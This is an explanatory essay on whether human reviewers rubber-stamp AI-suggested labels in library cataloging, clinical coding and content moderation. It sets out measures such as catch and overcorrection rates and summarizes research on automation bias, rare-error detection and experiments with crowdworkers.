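# Do human reviewers rubber-stamp machine suggestions in routine classification work?

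## What a human reviewer of machine labels does, and how the work is measured

Much routine classification now happens in two steps. A program reads an item, such as a library record, a patient's chart or a social media post, and proposes a label, called the suggestion. A person, called the reviewer, then accepts, changes or rejects it. Organizations like this arrangement because they expect it to be faster than labeling everything by hand, and because a person is still responsible for the result.

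The second advantage matters only if the reviewer would sometimes reject a suggestion. Rubber-stamping means approving suggestions without a check that could have changed the decision. It is hard to detect because careful and careless reviewers click the same button on most items. Researchers worry that automation bias (following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself) or anchoring (the pull of the first answer seen) could turn review into a formality. Detecting whether this has happened depends on what the job involves and exactly what is counted.

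### Three ordinary decisions

Suppose a cataloger is assigning subject headings, the standardized phrases under which readers look up a topic, to a history of water law in nineteenth-century India. A Library of Congress heading combines a topic with its subdivisions, in this case something like "Water resources development—Law and legislation—India—19th century", and composing one by hand takes a good knowledge of the rules. In September 2025 OCLC, the nonprofit that runs the shared library database WorldCat, added a button to its cataloging software that proposes such headings. OCLC's *WorldShare Record Manager release notes, September 2025* (2025) describes the process. When the cataloger clicks the button, the program sends the record to an AI service and, after a wait, opens a window over the record with proposed classification numbers and headings. Each suggestion comes with a link to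 an existing WorldCat record so that the cataloger can check it. OCLC (2025) reported in a presentation to catalogers that pilot testers had wanted a way to verify the suggestions.

According to OCLC's *View AI Metadata Enrichment suggestions*, the cataloger accepts a heading by ticking a box and clicking Insert. Ignoring a heading takes even less effort, because the cataloger just leaves the box unticked. Following the link takes longer, and replacing a poor heading with a good one takes as much work as assigning one without the software. The cataloger has an advantage over the software because the software works from the record, not the book. The service needs a title, and OCLC advises that a name and a summary improve the results. If the summary leaves out the century, only someone with the book can supply it.

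If a suggested heading names the wrong century and the cataloger inserts it anyway, a cataloger at another library who uses the same record may notice and can request a correction through OCLC's form, *Send a bibliographic record change request*. The Library of Congress corrects errors in its own records as time and resources allow, but does not respond to requests to add access points, the names and headings under which people search. A missing heading is therefore less likely to be fixed than a wrong one. A reader who searches under the right heading and doesn't find the book will probably never know they missed it. OCLC (2025) said when it announced the tools that catalogers' choices are used to improve later recommendations, so carelessly accepting a wrong heading counts in that heading's favor.

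Clinical coders translate a patient's chart into codes from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. Hospitals in Scandinavia receive part of their funding based on the codes they report (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*). Health services also use the codes to measure the volume and quality of care. Software that generates codes for a person to validate is called computer-assisted coding.

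Fusion CAC, from the American vendor Dolbey, is one commercial product of this kind. When a coder opens a chart, the suggested codes appear in a list headed "Unassigned". Dolbey's *Fusion CAC User Guide* explains that a left click on a code opens the document it came from, with the triggering words in yellow. A right click lets the coder assign the code, or edit it first to record whether the condition was present on admission and whether it is the principal diagnosis. When the coder submits the chart, everything in the "Assigned" list goes to the billing or abstraction system.

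If a doctor writes that a patient does not have pneumonia, and the software misses the "not" and suggests pneumonia, the coder can bring up the sentence with one click and easily see the mistake. Other mistakes are harder to catch because the software highlights only the words that triggered the code. The highlighting doesn't help the coder notice a lab result three documents away that is evidence against the code, or a diagnosis the software never suggested, which the coder can find only by reading the chart.

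Later checks may catch a bad code, though often long after it was approved. Dolbey's software has a role for an in-house auditor, who rechecks charts and scores the coder in a report card. In England, the coding procedure of RDaSH, an NHS trust, cites a national requirement to evaluate coded data regularly. In the United States, the Medicare agency audits the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, using certified coders to check the codes against medical records (CMS, 2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* that the agency planned new audits about every three months from February 2026, covering payment years 2020 to 2024, so a code can be questioned five or six years after it was approved.

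The moderator's task is the simplest of the three. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a classifier (a program that sorts posts by whether they break the rules) handles the clear cases itself. Meta's *How review teams work*, last updated in November 2024, describes reviewers who each get a queue of posts to judge one at a time, including posts the classifier can't label with confidence. Meta orders the work by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

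A reviewer might see a post that contains a racial slur. According to Meta's account of its reviewers' training, the review tool highlights slurs and offers pop-up definitions. The writer may be abusing someone, or may belong to the group the slur targets and be using the word with pride. The reviewer can leave the post up or take it down with about the same effort, but sending it to a specialist takes longer. The post's place in the queue and the highlighted word count as a suggestion even if no verdict appears on the screen, because they already point toward a violation.

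When a reviewer wrongly removes a post, its writer has good reason to appeal. The person most likely to notice a post that was wrongly left up is its target, who can report it. According to Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, the company also regularly audits a sample of decisions.

This job is shrinking, however. In March, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of the work and that the company would rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. By June, Meta aimed to move more than 90% of review for some formats to AI by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). In November, Harrison Dupré's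 *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) relayed complaints from Meta employees that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size and that users found wrong decisions harder to reverse. Meta disputes this and says that users can still appeal. If the employees are right, both the initial human review and the appeals process have weakened.

### Three forms of suggestion

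These screens present suggestions to reviewers in different ways, and the main difference is what happens when the reviewer does nothing.

When the machine offers a list of suggestions, no label is added unless the reviewer picks one. OCLC's window works this way, and so does Easy-ICD, the Norwegian research tool that Chomutare and colleagues tested, which offers five to seven codes and lets the coder select one or more. A list's weakness is that it may omit the right label. Lists are also awkward to score. It makes more sense to call a list wrong when it lacks the right code, and then look at what the coder did, than to credit a coder with catching five errors for passing over the five codes out of six that don't fit the chart.

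When the answer is pre-filled, by contrast, the machine's label stays in the field unless someone overwrites it, so doing nothing accepts it. People who prepare training data for AI call this pre-filling "pre-annotation".

The third form is a yes-or-no approval, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested in *Bias in the Loop*. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a sentence giving one greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. In one version, participants who answered "incorrect" could move straight on. In the other, they also had to type in the correct value. The first version makes "no" as easy to answer as "yes", but somebody else then has to find the correct label. The second provides the correction but makes answering "no" more work for the reviewer. Moderation mostly avoids this trade-off because there are only two possible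 labels, so rejecting one supplies the other.

### What to count

Every reviewed suggestion falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it was right and whether the reviewer accepted it. Beck and colleagues define their measures from these groups. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepted, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right suggestions that the reviewer changed. Accuracy is the share of all suggestions that the reviewer handled correctly. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer rejected or changed, which equals one minus the undercorrection rate.

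Write p for the share of suggestions that are wrong, u for the undercorrection rate and o for the overcorrection rate. The acceptance rate, the share of all suggestions that reviewers leave unchanged, is then

acceptance = (1 − p)(1 − o) + pu

The first term counts right suggestions left alone, and the second counts wrong ones let through. The residual error rate, the share of labels still wrong after review, is

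residual error = pu + (1 − p)o

which adds the errors the reviewer missed to the ones the reviewer introduced. The second formula assumes that the reviewer puts every caught error right. If only a share r of the caught errors get the correct label, the residual error grows by p(1 − u)(1 − r).

Suppose a system makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 25 of the 50 and wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct ones, so p is 5%, u is 50% and o is 2%.

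| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 931 | 25 | 956 |
| Reviewer changes | 19 | 25 | 44 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The reviewer accepts 95.6% of the suggestions, close to the 95% that a perfect reviewer would accept by changing only the 50 wrong ones. But after review, 44 of the 1,000 labels are still wrong, six fewer than if nobody had looked. The residual error rate is therefore 4.4%, against 5% without review. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate would think this reviewer close to ideal.

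A reviewer could do much better or much worse work on this batch and still have a 95.6% acceptance rate. The rate is the same whenever missed errors outnumber spoiled labels by six. A reviewer who misses six errors and spoils nothing leaves 0.6% of labels wrong, while one who misses all 50 and spoils 44 correct labels leaves 9.4% wrong, nearly twice the machine's error rate without review.

An acceptance rate alone can neither show nor rule out rubber-stamping. Careful reviewers will accept most suggestions if the suggestions are good, and a reviewer can lower the rate without checking anything by changing labels more or less at random. Even the undercorrection rate doesn't quite prove rubber-stamping, because a person can study an item closely and still miss the error. But it does show whether errors are getting through, which is usually what the organization needs to know.

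Review lowers the error rate only while the reviewer fixes more labels than they spoil, that is, while p(1 − u) is larger than (1 − p)o. In the example, this holds as long as the reviewer changes fewer than 25 of the 950 right suggestions, about 2.6%. The condition becomes harder to meet as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right labels to spoil. If only 1% of suggestions are wrong and the reviewer works as before, they fix 5 errors in 1,000 labels and spoil about 20 right ones, which raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.5%.

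Acceptance rates are nevertheless the easiest measure to get, because organizations can calculate them from the software's click logs alone. The other measures require knowing which suggestions were wrong. An organization can place known wrong suggestions in the queue (seeded errors) or have experts relabel a sample. The sample has to be fairly large, because at a 5% error rate, 100 relabeled decisions will contain about five wrong suggestions, too few to tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 80%.

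### When experts disagree about the right label

Researchers treat each suggestion as simply right or wrong when they score reviewers against a gold standard, a set of labels that they take to be correct. People made those labels too. For the gold standard in the Easy-ICD trial, one senior Swedish coder recoded 20 discharge summaries and could discuss difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague. Chomutare and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single coder could introduce bias and that a gold standard is inherently hard to create in clinical coding.

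Reviewers' accuracy is harder to measure in the other two jobs because there may be no single right answer. Meta acknowledges that two reviewers of the same post should in theory always agree, but can reach different decisions where its policies aren't specific enough. In *Changes to existing records*, which covers the files that set approved names and terms, OCLC asks catalogers not to report disagreements over choice of term as errors when the cataloging rules don't settle the matter. Beck and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing a task with an objective answer, a number in a table, and by taking their gold labels from a two-step expert process. This makes the scoring clearer, but the task is somewhat less like jobs where people disagree about what a post means.

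Small flaws in the gold standard greatly distort the undercorrection rate because wrong suggestions are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 suggestions, if the expert mistakenly marks as wrong 20 suggestions that the reviewer correctly accepted, the count of wrong suggestions rises to 70, of which the reviewer accepted 45. Measured undercorrection rises from 50% to 64%, even though the reviewer's decisions haven't changed.

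The scoring can also understate undercorrection. If the expert saw the machine's suggestions first and let through 10 of the 25 errors that the reviewer missed, only 40 suggestions are scored as wrong, 15 of which the reviewer accepted, and measured undercorrection drops to 38%. Beck and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. Annotators who have seen the same suggestion may agree because they all accepted the same mistake.

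The obvious remedy is to have more than one expert label each item without seeing the suggestion. This removes the machine's influence, but someone still has to decide what to do with the items on which the experts disagree. Dropping them gives a cleaner score but probably makes reviewers look more accurate than they are, since these are likely to be the items where a reviewer has most trouble telling a wrong suggestion from a right one.

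## Theories of why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

A low catch rate shows that errors are getting through but doesn't explain why. Checking may not be worth the reviewer's time, or the reviewer may check but be swayed by the suggestion. Errors may be so rare that the reviewer no longer expects any, or the reviewer may have good grounds for thinking the machine is more accurate. More than one of these can be true of the same person, but they call for different remedies. A bonus for accuracy might change the habits of a reviewer who is saving effort, but it probably won't help one who looks carefully and still sees what the machine suggested.

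### Saving effort

Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. A reviewer who cares only about their own time should check a suggestion when

p × d × L > c

As before, p is the share of suggestions that are wrong. d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the reviewer's own loss from an accepted error, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

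Suppose a check takes one minute and finds 80% of errors, and the reviewer later spends ten minutes dealing with queries about each error they accept. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes. If 20% are wrong, it saves 1.6 minutes and is worth doing. The break-even point is an error rate of 12.5%. A reviewer who checked everything when the software was poor might therefore stop once its error rate falls below that, without having become lazier.

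The reviewer's loss from an error can be much smaller than the organization's. If a wrong code takes up 100 minutes of a hospital's staff time, a check at a 5% error rate is worth four minutes to the hospital but only 0.4 minutes to the coder. If an auditor questions the code five years later, the coder may have changed jobs.

The inequality also leaves out the time it takes to make corrections. If fixing a caught error takes the reviewer k minutes, the gain from checking shrinks to p × d × (L − k). With a 20% error rate and a five-minute correction, the gain is 0.8 minutes, and checking is no longer worthwhile. This is one reason to expect reviewers to make fewer corrections when they have to supply the right answer themselves, as Beck and colleagues predicted and then found.

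Reviewers don't have to treat every suggestion alike, because some look more doubtful than others. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, builds this into a model of a recruiter who must decide whether a job candidate is good or bad. A program gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The scores of good candidates follow the density a·s^(a−1) and those of bad candidates a·(1−s)^(a−1), where a measures the program's precision. When a is 1 the score is pure noise. As a grows, good candidates' scores bunch up near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. If a share g of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

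P = g·s^(a−1) / [g·s^(a−1) + (1−g)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the program at no cost, or examine the candidate at a cost C and get the decision right for certain. C is expressed as a fraction of the value of a correct decision to the recruiter, and is less than one half. Examining the candidate is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1−C. Outside that range, the program's prediction is certain enough that the risk of error is smaller than C.

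A more precise program makes each unexamined decision safer, but it also leads the recruiter to examine fewer candidates. If half the candidates are good and C is 0.2, the model gives these results:

| Program's accuracy on its own | Candidates the recruiter doesn't examine | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 65% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 87.5% | 74% | 3.7% |
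| 94% | 88% | 2.2% |

Improving the program from 65% to 75% accuracy nearly triples the number of wrong decisions. The recruiter is still better off, because they value the effort saved more than the lost accuracy. All the remaining errors occur where the program's confidence was high.

The perfect score in the top row depends on the assumption that examining a candidate always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and expects that with fallible recruiters accuracy would still dip as the program improves, but would end up higher than it started. The same assumption also explains why people who underrate the program make better decisions in the model. Their distrust leads to extra checks, which can't do harm there, whereas real reviewers sometimes change right labels to wrong ones.

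To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, averaging about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 resumes for a software job, deciding whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The resumes came from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked unaided. The others received recommendations from a program that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and the instructions gave its approximate accuracy. The first 12 resumes were practice with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted.

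The table shows the main results for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Each figure for an assisted group is the average for unaided recruiters plus the estimated effect of the program that group used.

| | Unaided | 75% program | 85% program | Perfect program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per resume | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

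Recruiters with the 85% program followed it more often than those with the 75% program and spent about 11 seconds less on each resume. Their decisions were one percentage point less accurate, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer, but still borderline (p = 0.06), on a ten-point score that also includes the recruiters' confidence. Most of the benefit of the weaker program came from experienced recruiters. These results weakly support Dell'Acqua's suggestion that organizations may sometimes do better with a less accurate program.

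The timings only partly fit the model. In the model, people with no useful program work hardest, but in the experiment unaided recruiters spent about as long on each resume as those with the 85% program. Recruiters with the 75% program took about 50% longer than anyone else. So the better program didn't make people work less than they would have on their own. Perhaps weighing one's own view against a doubtful recommendation takes longer than forming a view.

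### Anchoring and automation bias

The effort theory assumes that a reviewer who checks an item will judge it fairly. Psychologists have doubted this since at least 1974, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring. A cataloger who has already seen "19th century" in a suggested heading may read an ambiguous preface as confirming it. The effect would be just as strong if the suggestion came from a colleague instead of a machine.

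Automation bias, by contrast, depends on the label coming from a machine. The reviewer doesn't look for evidence because they believe such machines are usually right. Research that Beck and colleagues summarize suggests that the bias grows when a system has performed well, and that people who see a system's strengths before its weaknesses rely on it more and make more errors. But people who have watched an algorithm make a mistake may avoid it afterwards, even if it does better than humans overall.

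Complacency is a related problem that concerns where the reviewer's attention goes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on both problems and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A coder who approves codes while answering doctors' queries may miss an error because they are barely looking at the screen. If this is the cause, removing the other work should help, but it would help much less if the coder gives the screen full attention and trusts what it shows. Researchers had usually treated complacency and bias separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model to explain both.

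Survey organizations had similar problems without AI. One person assigned a code to a written answer, such as a description of a job, and another checked it with the code in view. This is dependent review, which statisticians call dependent verification. Lars Lyberg and colleagues set out four principles in 2012 to explain how it goes wrong, and Beck and colleagues adapted them to AI suggestions. People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a label without examining it. They use rules of thumb, such as judging a program by its first few suggestions. Liking, knowing or trusting a source can override their reasoning. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume there is a reason for a suggestion even when it is wrong.

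The principle about mental effort restates the effort theory in psychological terms. The principle about expecting logic adds that a coder who meets a surprising code may assume the software found a test result they overlooked, and that the stranger the code, the stronger this assumption may be. Beck and colleagues drew no hypothesis from this principle because they could not observe whether annotators were assuming a pattern. They tested the others and found that attitudes toward AI were the best predictor of how well people performed.

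### Rare errors and long shifts

As a machine improves, the errors its reviewers are looking for become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 search task loosely modeled on airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later studies that found it in searches of mammograms, skin lesions and driving scenes.

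People miss a target either because they can't tell it from its surroundings (a failure of sensitivity) or because they notice something but want more evidence before reporting it (a strict criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, making them much more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller because small studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible results lacked usable data.

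For reviewers, the equivalent is a growing reluctance to call a suggestion wrong. But most reviewers don't learn straight away whether each decision was right, and Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. Each confirmed "no target" probably strengthens the expectation that the next image will be empty too. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people widen a category as its members become rarer. A reviewer who did this would begin rejecting borderline suggestions as the machine improved, so the overcorrection rate would rise.

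Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* casts further doubt on how far the effect of rarity applies to review. Twenty young adults searched for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food, and half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Many of the misses seem to have been keying errors by people who had got used to answering "no" and realized the mistake a moment later.

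With only ten people in each group, the study can't show that the effect disappeared, and the rise from 4% to 10% suggests that some of it remained. The study's explanation fits fast work, such as a moderator clicking through a queue, much better than slow work, such as a coder reading a long chart. Participants took under three seconds per display. Radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray, and a large 2003 study of radiologists by David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

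The rarity of a particular kind of error may matter as much as the overall error rate. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) found that players searching for illegal items in a game were much less likely to detect the rarer ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Clinical coding software with an overall error rate of 5% could still make hundreds of different mistakes, each occurring less than 0.15% of the time.

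Attention also fades during a shift. In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more signs of submarines the longer they were on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Mackworth had people watch a clock-like display for occasional signals. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) notes that urging people to pay attention made no difference, but a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline.

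Researchers have disagreed about the cause ever since. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate note the irony that detections didn't decline in Broadbent and Gregory's study. They also take seriously the simpler possibility that people look away or start thinking about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view of rare targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after tracking 60 people's mind wandering as they searched.

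The decline doesn't always appear. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Reviewing labels also differs from watching radar, because a wrong label stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were no less accurate on the second half of the scored resumes than on the first, though they worked faster. Fatigue may well matter over a full working day, but these experiments are weak evidence that it explains most missed errors in review.

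### When accepting is the right policy

Accepting a wrong suggestion, treated so far as a failure, can also be an unavoidable result of a good policy. If the machine is right more often than the reviewer when the two disagree, the reviewer should accept its suggestion even after a careful check.

Suppose a program sorts 1,000 posts into "allowed" and "not allowed" and is right about 98% of them. A moderator working alone would be right about 90%, and the two make their mistakes independently. The program gets 20 posts wrong, and the moderator would get 18 of those right. But the moderator would also get 98 of the other 980 wrong. They disagree on 116 posts, and the program is right about 98 of them. A moderator who overrules the program at every disagreement ends up with 100 errors, while one who always accepts its label has a catch rate of zero but ends up with only 20 errors.

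Dell'Acqua's recruiters show that people can defer too little. Recruiters with a perfect program were told it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations and were wrong each time they did. Recruiters whose program was right 85% of the time made the right decision only 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. For every 100 resumes, they must have rejected about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones.

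This is a strong argument against telling reviewers to trust their own judgment whenever they disagree with a good machine, but a much weaker one for accepting every suggestion, because reviewers are surer of some judgments than others. Suppose the moderator is certain about 10 of the 18 posts on which they are right and the program is wrong, and is never certain when mistaken. Overruling the program only on those 10 posts would cut the errors from 20 to 10, which is better than either always accepting its suggestions or always overruling it when they disagree. Similarly, a clinical coder who reads "no pneumonia" in a chart has no reason to accept a suggested pneumonia code, however accurate the software has been.

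Deferring to the machine also works badly when it repeats its mistakes. Studies of pre-annotated data suggest that its errors are more systematic than those of people who label without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues point out. Twenty wrong decisions scattered across all kinds of posts do limited harm to any one group, but if all 20 are posts in which members of a minority use a reclaimed slur, the program is silencing members of that minority, and this doesn't show in its 98% accuracy. In hospital statistics, random coding errors partly cancel out, but software that always misses the same diagnosis makes the disease look rarer than it is. A reviewer who spots a repeated error can prevent many more like it.

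Finally, the policy depends on knowing how accurate the machine is now. If its accuracy fell from 98% to 80% after an update, reviewers who accepted everything would still have a 100% acceptance rate, so that rate wouldn't reveal the drop. Somebody has to keep labeling a sample without following the machine. If an organization can justify deference on every item, it needs only the people who check the sample, not reviewers for every item.

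### Telling the explanations apart

Records of what reviewers looked at are more useful than a catch rate that falls as the machine improves, because saved effort, automation bias, rare errors and justified deference all predict that fall. If coders accept wrong codes without opening the supporting documents, anchoring during a careful check can't be the main problem. If they open the right document, spend the usual time on it and still accept the code, saved effort is an unlikely explanation. The next step would be to give the same charts to similar coders without suggestions. If these coders find the right code, the suggestion probably misled the first group, but if they make the same mistake, the chart is hard to code.

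The effort theory predicts that reviewers will check more and catch a larger share of wrong suggestions when they have a greater personal stake in accuracy. Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from bonuses, but such a result counts against the theory only if the bonuses were large enough to compensate reviewers for the time that checking takes. An improvement would also be somewhat ambiguous evidence, because motivation can reduce the low-prevalence effect too.

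Telling reviewers that errors have become more common, without changing the queue, should help show whether they accept suggestions by calculation or out of habit. Reviewers who weigh the effort of checking against its benefits should start checking more at once, while those who click "accept" out of habit may not change. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants to resist automatic "no" answers, and those without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest targets. If fading attention is the cause, catch rates should fall during a shift and recover after a break.

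The easiest way to detect deference is to ask reviewers for their own label before showing them the machine's. Reviewers who accept suggestions to save effort have then already done the work and have little reason to abandon a correct label, while those who defer to the machine will often switch to its wrong one. Whether deferring is justified depends on the machine's record with that kind of item, so the machine's overall accuracy doesn't justify accepting its suggestions just as readily in categories where reviewers know it does badly.

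## Experiments with hired annotators

Researchers who hire people to review labels can plant errors, so they know which suggestions are wrong. They can also change one part of the task at a time to measure its effect. Most recruit crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through websites such as Prolific.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people in the United States each check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the supposedly AI-generated figures by hand to control where the errors fell, and modeled the errors on mistakes that language models had made with such tables.

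The experiment varied three things, each in two versions, and assigned participants at random to one of the eight combinations. Some participants had to type in the right value when they called a figure incorrect, while others could move on. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether a first impression of the AI would last. Half the participants saw an offer of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%, on top of the basic payment of £1.95.

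Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong, and only these seven counted toward the results. Answering "incorrect" every time would have scored 57%, and accepting everything would have scored 43%. Participants averaged about 67%.

The annotators' catch rate depended heavily on what was wrong with the figure. They caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, which gave the value for another year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. The rules were at the bottom of every screen.

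Anyone who compares two numbers can see an altered digit, so participants who missed one probably didn't look closely, but those who missed a broken rule may have looked closely without realizing anything was wrong. Lack of knowledge also led participants to reject a correct figure from BlackBerry's report. To judge it, they had to know about two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% got it right. Because only three of the seven suggestions were correct, the errors on this figure added 26 percentage points to the average overcorrection rate.

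The timings also suggest that many mistakes weren't careless. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and mistakes made by clicking without looking should take less time. Still, after adjusting for other differences between people, Beck and colleagues found that participants who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

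Participants who had to type in the right value called fewer figures incorrect. They accepted more of the wrong ones, and this is the result that Beck and colleagues emphasize in their abstract. But they also rejected fewer of the right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). Even that small difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to answer "incorrect" without making their answers worse overall. (The scores count only the yes-or-no answer, not whether the typed value was right.)

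The harm from this reluctance depends on what happens to a rejected figure. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the suggestions and another could correct the rejected ones. A false alarm then does little harm, because the second person will often notice that the figure was right, but nobody rechecks an error that the first person accepted. If the reviewer's correction is final, false alarms matter much more. When 5% of suggestions are wrong, lowering the overcorrection rate by one percentage point prevents 19 times as many errors as lowering the undercorrection rate by the same amount, because there are 19 times as many right suggestions as wrong ones.

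A week before the task, 3,187 people answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey, and 1,230 of them later checked the machine's figures. The more skeptical half caught more errors than those who liked AI and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. People who had not taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts, so an ordinary group of crowdworkers may lean toward trusting the machine.

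But skepticism was a good policy in an experiment where more than half of the suggestions were wrong. With a program that is right 95% of the time, the skeptics' extra false alarms could easily outweigh the extra errors they catch. Beck and colleagues also didn't assign attitudes at random, so skeptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways that the survey didn't measure.

The other two manipulations had no clear effect. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start did no better or worse on the last seven than those who saw three right ones. This counts against the idea that reviewers quickly settle on an opinion of a system and stop checking. But people may learn to distrust an AI only from the errors they notice, and some participants will have missed the early ones.

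The bonus was a weak test of whether money makes reviewers more careful. Only one participant in ten could win it, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person for about nine minutes' work on the tables. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small or have seemed out of reach. They also suggest that people may already have been doing their best, which fits the timings and the low scores on the two hardest tables.

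### Labeling interviews with a model's help

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't tell how often people would have made the same mistakes on their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included such a group in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, for which they hired 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from recorded community conversations. The main set was 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "Family & Friends" for someone who mentioned relatives as a factor in a health decision. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

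One group worked unaided. The others saw labels that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had chosen for the quote. Some saw these labels as a list of suggested tags below the quote, some saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and some saw the suggested answers already highlighted on the form.

Schroeder and colleagues then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the human majority had also chosen. They repeated the calculation with stricter majorities:

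| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4 was highest, at 38%, when the answers were highlighted on the form. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how often a simple majority agreed with GPT-4, which is more consistent with anchoring than with automation bias. However, some people who saw the unattributed list may have guessed its origin.

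Annotators who saw GPT-4's labels took longer, spending between 66 and 79 seconds on each quote compared with 54 seconds for unaided annotators. Part of the increase may be due to an extra question asking how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions also felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community better. They failed simple test questions about as often as the unaided group, so the suggestions didn't obviously stop them from reading the quotes.

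It is harder to say whether their labels got worse. Unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, and many of these quotes have more than one reasonable reading. With 20 labels to consider, a person can easily overlook one that fits. If the suggestions drew attention to overlooked labels, some of the movement toward GPT-4 was an improvement.

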